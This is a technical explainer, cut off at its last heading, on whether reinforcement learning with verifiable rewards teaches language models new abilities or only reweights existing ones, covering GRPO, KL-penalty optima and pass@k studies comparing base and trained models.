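# Does reinforcement learning only reweight what a language model could already do?

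## Background: how language models are trained with rewards, and how their reach is measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers to questions, a scoring rule gives each answer a reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model to do things it could not do before or only makes some of the things it already did more frequent.

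### The stages of training

Between pretraining and RL, models usually go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they learn to imitate example responses. This is usually called distillation when a stronger model wrote the examples. Unlike SFT, which supplies the answers, RL can reward a good answer only after the model produces it itself, and much of the dispute depends on that difference.

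Rewards have come mainly from two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second network on people's judgements of which response is better, then use it to score the model's responses. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open recipe for training after pretraining, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a variant in which a program scores the responses, for example by comparing a final answer with the known solution. The objective is the expected reward minus a KL penalty, which grows as the model's distribution over responses (its "policy") moves away from where it started.

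"Base model" strictly means a model that has only learned to predict text, but in practice it often means whatever model the reward training started from. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) use a small model as the base for their main experiments, and that model had already learned from the written solutions of a much stronger one. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes a now-common middle stage that trains the model on worked reasoning before RL starts, and doubts whether a "true base model" with little of this ability still exists. So a study may find that RL added nothing new to the base model only because an earlier training stage had already taught it the relevant abilities.

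### One training step

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the details of an RLVR run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The run produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with RL right after pretraining, without SFT. Each training step used 32 questions and 16 sampled responses, or rollouts, per question. Every prompt used a fixed template with instructions to write out the reasoning before the answer.

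Suppose one of the 32 questions is this one, from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for secondary-school students. A town has 900 residents. Of these, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 a set of golf clubs, 562 a garden spade, and all 900 a bag of candy hearts. Exactly 437 own two of the four things and exactly 234 own three. How many own all four? The answer is 73. The model writes 16 solutions, and a checker looks only at the number at the end of each. Say four of them end in 73. Those four get a reward of 1 and the other twelve get 0. (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, which can be left aside here.)

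Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), turns these rewards into an update. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With four successes in sixteen, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes the tokens of the correct rollouts somewhat more probable in their contexts and those of the wrong rollouts somewhat less probable, within limits on how far one step may go. A single success among sixteen would score +3.87, so the update reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. With no successes, every reward would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from the question.

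Older algorithms train another large network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group average instead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this is why developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt. DeepSeek repeated the step 10,400 times, for a total of about 5.3 million graded rollouts. DeepSeek never showed the model a worked solution during the run.

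A rollout can also be much longer than an answer to a contest problem. In a production run at Microsoft AI, the median mathematics or science rollout took 7 minutes and a single turn, while the median software-engineering rollout took 93 minutes and 249 turns (Lambert, 2026, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*).

### Why some expected discovery and others elicitation

The hope that RL would discover things came from games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, described a Go program that began with random moves, saw no human games and learned only by playing itself. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and it developed unconventional strategies. The network started with no knowledge of Go, so RL must have done more than bring out existing abilities.

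DeepSeek had a similar aim for language models. Its researchers skipped SFT because they hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit exploration. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and at one stage the word "wait" suddenly became more common as the model stopped to recheck its work. The researchers called this an "aha moment" and took it as a sign of new reasoning strategies.

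*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points to two differences that weaken the analogy with Go. The number of possible responses is vastly larger than the number of moves in any game, so a language model that started from random text would almost never earn a reward. It has to start from pretraining, which makes its early attempts sensible enough for some to succeed. As a result, nearly everything it tries during training is something pretraining already made likely, and attempts far from that are mostly nonsense and lose reward. AlphaGo Zero also had a search algorithm that found better moves than its network alone would have chosen, and plain RLVR has no equivalent.

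Self-correction doesn't have to come from RL either. Yue and colleagues show a response to the four-possessions problem from Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model. The model gets an impossible negative number, writes that "there is an error in our calculations", and starts again, twice.

DeepSeek's own earlier work had pointed towards elicitation, the view that RL brings out abilities a model already has. In *DeepSeekMath*, RL raised the accuracy of a majority vote over many sampled answers but did not raise the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples. The researchers attributed the gain to promoting correct responses the model could already produce "rather than the enhancement of fundamental capabilities". They limited this finding to their own set-up, which they suspected had contributed to the result because they had reused questions from the SFT stage and used the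 simplest sampling method.

The small scale of RL also used to suggest that it mostly elicited abilities the model already had. By Lambert's figures, the RL behind DeepSeek-R1 took about 5% as many GPU-hours as its pretraining, and it would be surprising if so little training added many new abilities. For Beam, a model from October 2026, RL took more than 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as pretraining. GPU-hours somewhat overstate the amount of RL training, because so much of the time is spent on sampling, but the argument from RL's small scale no longer holds for such models.

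### Measuring reach with pass@k

A rise in average accuracy is consistent with both views. A model whose accuracy rises from 15.6% to 77.9% may have learned to solve new problems, or it may now reliably solve problems it used to solve about one time in six. To tell these apart, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem.

The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary average accuracy. At large k the measure shows coverage, the set of problems the model can solve at all within that many tries. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

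pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nobody knows p exactly. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that most later work uses. Draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. Then

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n, without replacement, are all wrong. With four samples, one of them correct, the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. Putting the observed rate of 25% into the simpler formula gives 44%, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. Their method has assumptions of its own, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) sets out: the samples must be independent, and n should be reasonably large relative to k. Yue and colleagues set n equal to the largest k they plot. At that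 last point the estimate for each problem can only be 0 or 1, so the right-hand end of such a curve is its noisiest part.

An invented example shows why the choice of k matters. A base model solves each of 100 problems on 5% of attempts. After reward training, it solves 80 of them on 90% of attempts and never solves the other 20.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
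| 1 | 5.0% | 72.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 80.0% |
| 32 | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 80.0% |

With one attempt, the trained model scores fourteen times as high as the base model. At 32 attempts the base model overtakes it, and at 100 the base model solves nearly everything while the trained model remains at 80. Yue and colleagues measured this kind of crossover in mathematics and coding. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found it in tasks where the model uses tools over many turns.

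The same formula also gives the probability that a group of rollouts in training includes at least one success. If the base model solves a problem 5% of the time, that probability is 56% for a group of 16. In the other 44% of cases, all 16 rollouts fail and GRPO gets no signal about correctness from that problem.

Temperature, the setting that controls how varied the samples are, can distort the comparison. Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100 in one of their models, so using a single temperature for the whole curve can favour one end. Pass@k also assumes a perfect way to pick out a right answer among the k. For a user who can't check the answers, a base model's lead at k = 100 may be useless.

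A model can also reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Faulty reasoning can also end in the right answer, as it does in the response with the two restarts. Yue and colleagues present that response as a correct solution, and its final answer of 73 is right, but the model adds the four holdings to 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, and the two errors cancel. Yue and colleagues did read the successful answers to the hardest AIME problems, and judged that for five of six the base model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. Code is a safer test because a wrong program seldom passes a full set of tests by accident.

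### What "only reweights" can mean

The statement that RL only reweights can make three separate claims, and different evidence bears on each.

Taken literally, the claim that RL only reweights means that RL never raises a response's probability from exactly zero. This is true almost by construction. As Wu and colleagues explain, the last layer of a language model gives every token some positive probability, so every finite response that the generation rules permit also has positive probability. (Sampling settings that cut off unlikely tokens do create real zeros, but changing the settings removes them.) The same is true of an untrained network with random parameters, so in this sense pretraining also only reweights. The literal claim therefore needs no experiment to establish it, and it can't be used to determine what RL teaches.

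Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore consider a model's practical reach instead of everything it could possibly produce. They define this reach as the behaviours a model can produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. Elicitation makes behaviours within that reach more reliable, and creation extends the reach. They add that the training method alone doesn't determine which of the two occurs, since SFT on a stronger model's solutions can extend a model's reach, while RL under a strong KL penalty may not.

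This view can be tested with pass@k at large k, because it implies that after RL no problem becomes solvable that was not solvable before at a realistic number of samples. *KARL* (2026), a study of agents trained with RL for knowledge tasks, predicts that if RL only sharpens, scores should rise at k = 1 and stay much the same at large k, whereas new capability should lift the whole curve. In its own experiments the whole curve rose, so the measured results are mixed. The answer also depends on how many samples are drawn. A problem that a model solves on average once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of being solved at least once in 1,024 samples and about a 56% chance in 8,192. Two laboratories could therefore both measure correctly and still disagree about whether the problem was newly solved after training or solvable all along.

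The remaining claim is that RL forms no new skills and only selects among those the model already has. Pass@k is a poor test of this, because reach can grow without any new skill. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in a million attempts, too rarely for any ordinary test to detect. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the whole solution succeeds 36% of the time, even though the model could already perform every step before training.

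To test the claim about skills, researchers need to know what the model had learned before RL began, so they need tasks whose components they control. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports one such experiment, using chains of algebra problems in which each problem uses the result of the one before. RL on chains of three to five problems substantially improved performance on those chains when the SFT data had included chains of two. Without chains of two in the SFT data, RL brought no improvement, although the model could solve the separate problems. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that this result is in tension with an earlier experiment, which found that RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

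## What a reward update does to the probabilities of answers

An RLVR run changes a network's parameters in many small steps, each meant to raise the average reward. Short equations describe both a single step and the policy that the steps would ideally reach. Comparing them shows which limits on RL come from the training objective and which come from sampling.

### From average reward to a gradient step

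Take one prompt. Write π(y) for the probability that the model gives response y, and R(y) for the reward of that response. The average reward is

J = Σ π(y) R(y),

where the sum runs over all possible responses. To raise J, the algorithm needs its gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises J fastest. The rewards don't depend on the parameters, so the gradient is Σ R(y) ∇π(y). Nobody can add up that many terms, and in this form the sum isn't an average that sampling could estimate. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the standard way out, which dates from 1992. Because ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y),

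∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y).

Every term now has the factor π(y), so the sum, called the policy gradient, is an average over responses the model produces. The algorithm estimates it by sampling responses, multiplying ∇log π(y) for each response by that response's reward, and averaging the results. A small step along ∇log π(y) makes y more probable. A response the model never samples contributes nothing to the estimate.

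The probability of a response y, written π(y), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so ∇log π(y) has one term per token, and the same reward multiplies every term. If a correct solution contains a pointless detour, the update therefore reinforces the detour as much as the decisive step. The effect of the useless parts averages out only over many samples.

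Subtracting the same constant from every reward does not change the average step. In that average, the constant multiplies Σ π(y) ∇log π(y), which equals Σ ∇π(y), the gradient of the total probability. The total is always 1, so its gradient is zero. A well-chosen constant does reduce the noise in the estimate of that step.

### The group score, and when it vanishes

Mroueh (2025) shows in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that when the group is large enough to reflect the model's success rate p on a question, GRPO gives a correct response a score of √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one a score of −√(p/(1 − p)). When p is 25%, these scores are +1.73 and −0.58, as in the earlier example.

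Dividing by the group's standard deviation, unlike subtracting a constant, changes the average step. It multiplies a question's gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate on that question. This factor is 2 for a question the model gets right half the time and about 32 for one it gets right once in 1,000 attempts. If a model had a single adjustable number, the log-odds of answering correctly, the gradient of its success rate with respect to that number would be p(1 − p). The log-odds would then grow about 250 times more slowly on the harder question than on the easier one without the division, and about 16 times more slowly with it.

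A small group gives only part of this help. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a group of 16 contains a success 1.6% of the time (1 − 0.999^16). When it does, the success rate within the group is 1 in 16, so the correct rollout scores 3.87 instead of the 31.6 that the true rate would give. Averaged over many groups, successes on this question get about an eighth of the weight given by the large-group formula.

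In the other 98.4% of groups, all sixteen rewards are 0, so the rewards don't make the wrong answers any more or less probable. The rewards also have no effect when all sixteen answers are correct. *DSDR* (2026), which proposes an extra reward for variety, points out that when all the scores are zero, only the KL penalty still acts on the model.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 1.6 passes over the training questions, so the model attempted an average question only about 26 times in the whole run. If its success rate on a question had stayed at 1 in 1,000, it would have had a 2.5% chance of earning even one reward for that question. The model could therefore hardly have improved on a question that hard through its successes on that question alone. If it did improve, most of the improvement had to come from practice on other questions, which changed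 the parameters that all questions share.

### The policy that the objective favours

Suppose now that sampling is free and the network can represent any distribution at all. Write π0 for the starting policy and b for the weight of the KL penalty. The objective is then

Σ π(y) R(y) − b Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π0(y)].

The second sum is the KL divergence from the starting policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. A multiplier λ keeps the probabilities summing to 1, and setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

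R(y) − b(log[π(y)/π0(y)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives the optimum

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(R(y)/b) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best policy is the starting policy with each response multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. Here "RL only reweights" is an exact mathematical statement.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, exp(R(y)/b) is the evidence from the reward, and the optimum is the posterior. They started from the problem that, without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever text scores highest, which they argue would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The penalty keeps the model a distribution over many texts.

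When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimum multiplies the odds of being correct by exp(1/b). A starting success rate p becomes

pa / (1 + p(a − 1)), with a = exp(1/b),

a form that Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, use to work out what rare successes cost. With b = 0.1 the factor a is about 22,000. The table sets the optimum beside the sampling needed to find a success.

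| Starting success rate | Best policy, b = 0.1 | Best policy, b = 0.001 | Groups of 16 with a success | Samples for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.96% | nearly 100% | 81% | 29 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | nearly 100% | 1.6% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18% | nearly 100% | 0.016% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% | nearly 100% | 0.0000016% | about 3 billion |

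The second column falls sharply because the KL penalty exceeds the reward when the answers start out too unlikely. Moving all the probability onto answers that started with probability p gives a KL divergence of log(1/p). For 1 in 1,000 that is 6.9, so with b = 0.1 the penalty is 0.69, less than the reward of 1. For 1 in a billion the penalty would be 2.1, more than the reward, so the move isn't worth making.

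DeepSeek used a weight of 0.001 for R1-Zero, which makes the odds factor exp(1000), a number with 435 digits. Suppose only one 1,000-token solution counted as correct, and the starting model gave each of its tokens a probability of one half. The whole solution would have a probability of about 10^−301 under the starting model, yet the best policy would produce it almost every time. Some strings are so improbable that even this factor would not make them likely, but it is large enough for any solution that is moderately plausible under the pretrained model.

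Every 400 steps, DeepSeek also replaced the reference model, from which the penalty measures distance, with the current model. Each replacement lets the same factor apply again. Even with b = 0.1, an answer that started at 1 in a billion would reach 33% at the second optimum and 99.99% at the third. A penalty of this kind slows changes to the policy but does little to limit the total change over a long run.

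GRPO's optimum differs from the textbook formula in two ways, and both weaken the penalty further. Mroueh shows that dividing by the standard deviation changes the odds factor to exp(1/(b√(p(1 − p)))), where p is the previous policy's success rate. Since √(p(1 − p)) is at most one half, the factor is at least exp(2/b), ignoring a small constant that GRPO adds for stability. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds that, once the policy has settled, GRPO's way of estimating the penalty makes the penalty behave like a KL divergence in the opposite direction. For a 0-or-1 reward, the best policy would then give response y the probability b·π0(y)/(λ − R(y)), with λ above 1. Wrong answers would have a total probability below b, so with b = 0.1, correct answers would end above 90% from any starting probability above zero, even 1 in a billion.

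Real runs fall far short of these optima. Mroueh trained a model with half a billion parameters on grade-school word problems with b = 0.1, and its average success rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. Under the formula, any question with a starting success rate of even 1% should have ended close to 100%. We should expect some shortfall, because the formula describes training on the question itself, while these questions were held out and the model made only one pass through the training set. Mroueh attributes the rest of the gap to computational and statistical error. Success rates that started at zero barely changed.

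At the weights developers use, the model is held back by the number of attempts it gets rather than by the objective, as the last two columns of the table show. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's whole run had about 5.3 million rollouts across all its questions, while finding one success at a rate of 1 in a billion would take some 3 billion attempts at a single question. Shu and colleagues make this point about training on a fixed set of samples from the starting model. Such training can shift probability among the responses in the set, but more passes over it can't raise the probability of a response that isn't there. If successes are rare but not absent, they recommend sampling again from the improved model, because a success that has gone from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 turns up ten times as often in the next round.

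### Why exact reweighting cannot lose a problem

At the optimum, the new success rate pa/(1 + p(a − 1)) is higher than p for every p strictly between 0 and 1, because a is greater than 1. Pass@k rises with p at every k, so exact reweighting improves pass@k on every such trained prompt for any number of attempts. It therefore can't make the trained and base models' pass@k curves cross. This assumes that the reward depends only on correctness, since a formatting bonus could in principle favour neat wrong answers over untidy right ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) draws the same conclusion. If a trained model solves fewer problems than its base model in many attempts, the cause must be how training approximates the optimum, with finite sampling and parameters shared across prompts.

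A model can lose variety among its correct answers without losing coverage, though the two are easy to confuse. Under the exact optimum, the probabilities of all correct answers to a prompt grow by the same factor, so a method that was twice as common as another stays twice as common. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves this for a simple RL process with a KL penalty, provided that it converges. Without the penalty, a policy that always gives the same correct answer and one that spreads its probability over all correct answers both earn the maximum 0-or-1 reward, as Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) observe in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*.

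Lochab and colleagues show that the expected gradient step widens the gap between two correct methods in proportion to the difference in their probabilities, because the more common one appears in more rollouts. If one method has a probability of 20% and another 5%, a group of 16 rollouts contains on average 3.2 examples of the first and 0.8 of the second, and 44% of groups contain none of the second. Whenever that happens, the first method gains probability and the second loses it, even though both are correct. A method whose probability is far below one divided by the group size gets almost no signal and can't recover. In a toy model with three correct outputs, nearly all the probability moved to the output that started slightly ahead. When the outputs started with equal probabilities, chance determined which one ended up with most of the probability.

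*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of collapse to the objective itself and says the KL penalty only counteracts it. Lochab and colleagues' formula partly supports this, since the gap widens on average even without bad luck in sampling. But a model that has collapsed to one correct answer for a prompt still solves that prompt every time. Losing the other methods reduces coverage only on other problems where one of them was the only method that would have worked.

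Success on a prompt can fall only if an update affects responses other than the ones it came from. This can happen because responses share parameters, and with finite sampling nothing corrects the damage. If a model instead stored a separate number for every response to every prompt, its success rate on a prompt could never fall. A GRPO group without a success would change nothing, and a mixed group would raise the numbers for the sampled correct answers and lower those for the sampled wrong ones.

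A base model that solves a question once in 100 attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training samples answers in groups of eight, 92% of the groups contain no success, so for most of the run the question has no effect on the parameters, while updates from other questions keep changing them. If those changes happen to cut the success rate to 1 in 1,000, the chance of solving the question in 256 attempts falls to 23%. Groups with a success also become about ten times rarer, which makes recovery less likely.

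Zhou looked for this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model trained with groups of eight and no KL penalty. On a set of olympiad-level problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 slipped from 69.1% to 68.3%, a change of about one standard deviation between runs. Although the overall drop was small, there were losses on problems that the base model solved in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. The number of losses is uncertain because Zhou's tables list 654 lost problems in this group but only 201 among all problems, a total that should include the group.

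An intervention by Zhou gives better support. Zhou took eight samples from the frozen base model for each question. If none was correct, the training dropped the reward for that question and only penalized movement away from the base model. With this change, pass@256 rose to 73.0% and pass@1 to 29.0%. If the model had been getting worse at those questions because of their own rewards, removing them from training should have worked as well, but that gave a pass@256 of 70.5% in a single run.

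Other experiments have measured more directly how learning some problems affects others. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) tracked the probability of correct solutions that the base model had written, and found that learning some problems lowered the probability of correct solutions to others, an effect the researchers call negative interference. This can also happen between subjects. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), training two families of models to follow instructions made correct mathematics solutions harder to find by sampling. The training mainly changed how responses began, and experiments that controlled the opening suggested that the models had switched to a different approach more than they had lost the ability to solve the problems.

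### Whole answers and single steps

A language model gives every finite response a probability above zero, so coverage always refers to a number of attempts. The softmax function, which turns the model's scores for possible next tokens into probabilities, takes the exponential of each score, and an exponential is never zero. Even a token that scores 30 points below the highest-scoring token can get a probability of about 1 in 10 trillion.

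Every string has a probability above zero both before and after training, regardless of what the model learned, so the exact support (the set of responses with nonzero probability) doesn't change. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL-regularized optimum gives every response a nonzero probability if the starting policy did.

Researchers therefore use a threshold instead. *SAGE* (2026) counts a response as within a model's "empirical support" only if its probability exceeds a small cutoff, which in the paper's theory depends on the number of rollouts. *MInTRL* (2026) uses two cutoffs, a higher one for responses probable enough for the model to sample and a lower one for responses probable enough for it to learn from if something else supplies them. Some correct responses fall between the two, and the paper's method tries to reach them by making small corrections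 to the model's own rollouts, whereas text from an outside source mostly falls below both cutoffs.

*SAGE* derives from its definition that conventional RLVR is "fundamentally incapable" of expanding empirical support. On this account, any correct response that the trained model gives with a fair probability must already have been above the cutoff in the starting model. However, Wu and colleagues found that RLVR did enable models to solve some new problems on selected tasks, although it lost more than it gained. The theorem treats probability as shifting between whole responses, and at that level its reasoning is hard to fault, because training can't reinforce a response the model never samples. But the policy gradient acts on tokens, through parameters that are shared across many contexts.

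As in the earlier 20-step example, improvements in single steps multiply over a long answer. If a model gets each step of a ten-step solution right 10% of the time, it completes the solution once in ten billion attempts. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it succeeds in 35% of attempts. The odds of getting a single step right have grown by a factor of 81, which is an ordinary reweighting of choices the model already made one time in ten, but the complete solution has become 3.5 billion times as frequent.

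Training on the ten-step problem alone can't produce that change, because almost every group of rollouts would fail, but training on shorter problems that need the same steps can. A two-step problem succeeds 1% of the time at the start, so 15% of groups of 16 contain a success, which is enough for training to begin. Once each step succeeds half the time, the ten-step problem succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, and 1.6% of groups contain a success. Rewarding partial progress is another way to get a training signal from the long problem. All of this can happen through reweighting single steps, so RL can produce answers that are new for every practical purpose even if it only reweights tokens.

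The arithmetic optimistically assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that a step learned in one problem works equally well in another. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold. In the experiment with chained algebra problems, being able to solve the separate problems was not enough for RL on the chains to work.

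## Base models overtake trained models when many attempts are allowed

Exact reweighting would raise pass@k at every k. In practice, the base model often overtakes the trained model once both get enough attempts. *DeepSeekMath* reported an early sign of this, though only for one instruction-tuned model on two mathematics benchmarks. In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared many pairs of models, and much of the later argument about RLVR is about how to interpret their pass@k curves.

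### The comparison

Most of the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested were public. Four came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that ran GRPO on three Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and on Llama-3.1-8B. The training problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Yue and colleagues added Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two RL-trained models with strong AIME results. They used six benchmarks, ranging in difficulty from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME. They also tested two models trained to write code and one trained on geometry problems with diagrams. The starting models for code and images had already been fine-tuned, so they were base models only in a loose sense.

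Yue and colleagues gave both models in a pair the same prompt, without worked examples, and let them write up to 16,384 tokens (32,000 for the larger coding model). They drew 128 samples per problem on most of the larger mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on the AIME. At each step, they sampled at a temperature of 0.6 from only the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. A solution that needed a token outside that set could not appear, however many samples they drew.

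The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts. Oat-Zero and DAPO started nearly 30 points ahead on the AIME but also fell behind. The coding and geometry models showed the same pattern.

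The base models solved nearly all the problems that the trained models solved, along with others that the trained models missed. Of the 30 AIME problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of 51 coding problems, the trained model alone solved one and its starting model alone solved four.

Yue and colleagues tested whether the trained model's reasoning was new by measuring its perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so predictable text has low perplexity. The trained model's responses had about the same perplexity as the base model's more predictable responses. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model could already produce all the reasoning paths the trained model uses.

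The test is too weak to support that conclusion. It covered two AIME problems, with 16 responses per problem from each model. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so it can stay low even when the base model would rarely take a decisive step. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one token that the base model gives a one-in-a-million probability. Compared with a token the model was certain of, that token raises the solution's perplexity by only 1.4% but makes the solution a million times less likely.

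### Six algorithms and longer training

Public models differ in their data and training recipes, so Yue and colleagues also ran their own experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level math problems from Omni-MATH and held out 821 others for testing. They compared GRPO with five other RL algorithms, using 8 rollouts per question and no KL penalty. They then continued the GRPO run to test the effect of more training.

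| Model | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |
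| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On the Omni-MATH test problems, the trained models' pass@1 was 41 to 45 points below the base model's pass@256, whichever algorithm was used to train them. Yue and colleagues took this as evidence that current algorithms leave most of the base model's potential unused. But the comparison is between one attempt and 256, so it shows how much more reliable a trained model could become, not whether training reduced coverage. On MATH500, where the base model solves almost every problem within 256 attempts, the gap was only 21 to 23 points.

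Coverage hardly changed in the runs with the six algorithms. At k = 256, three of the six trained models matched or slightly beat the base model on Omni-MATH, and all six slightly beat it on MATH500. Any crossover on MATH500 would therefore have to come at a larger k.

The decline appeared with longer training. Between steps 150 and 450, GRPO's average accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% (the base model scored 9.9%), while pass@256 on the same problems fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. On the test problems, pass@256 fell by 4.4 points, or about 36 problems, and pass@1 rose by only 3.2 points. At 128 questions per step, 450 steps are almost 29 passes over the 2,000 training questions, compared with 1.6 passes for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. By then the model was improving mainly on questions it had practised many times, so the small training set may partly explain the loss of coverage.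 A longer run on more varied questions might not have the same effect.

Yue and colleagues also tried three changes that might have preserved coverage. One was raising the number of rollouts per question from 8 to 32, which helped a little at large k, as expected, because larger groups more often include a rare success. But they lacked the computing power to continue this run past 220 steps. Longer training reduced coverage, so some of the benefit may have come from stopping early.

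Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably. A penalty that weak can do little to keep a model near its starting point, but that doesn't explain why pass@128 fell, and Yue and colleagues don't explain it either.

They also tested whether the trained model fell behind only because its outputs had become less random. They raised its temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, as measured by entropy. Pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so reduced randomness did not fully explain the gap.

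### How often the crossover is real

Neighbouring points on a pass@k curve are estimated from the same samples, so their errors tend to be correlated, and separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) built a confidence band for the difference between the two curves across the whole range of k, and counted a crossover only if the band showed the trained model ahead at some k and behind at a larger k.

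Of nine public RL-trained models, including the four from SimpleRL-Zoo, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. None did after a correction for the nine comparisons. This result weakens the claim that base models always overtake trained ones, but it doesn't show that the original crossovers were noise. Yang used 1,000 problems, half from MATH-500 and half from a public RL training set, and none from Minerva, where the base model's lead was about 9 points.

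The length limit on responses also affected whether the curves crossed, because many of the base model's unfinished solutions counted as failures under the shorter limits. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the base model for DeepScaleR-1.5B reached the limit in 30.6% of its responses and DeepScaleR in 12.2%, and the curves did not cross. At 16,000 tokens they crossed, but not clearly enough to pass the test. At 32,000, where the base model reached the limit in only 5.6% of its responses, the crossover passed the test.

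Yang then used the longest limit on 1,060 competition problems, chosen to avoid overlap with DeepScaleR's training data. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model at some k between 11 and 63. Two with 7 billion parameters showed no statistically supported loss up to k = 128. In a more controlled experiment, Yang trained four versions of one small base model with GRPO and tested them on 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model at around k = 200 and were still behind at k = 4,096. Yang traces the crossovers to 2% to 3% of the problems the base model could solve, on which training had left the model repeating the same wrong answer.

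### Distillation can raise the whole curve

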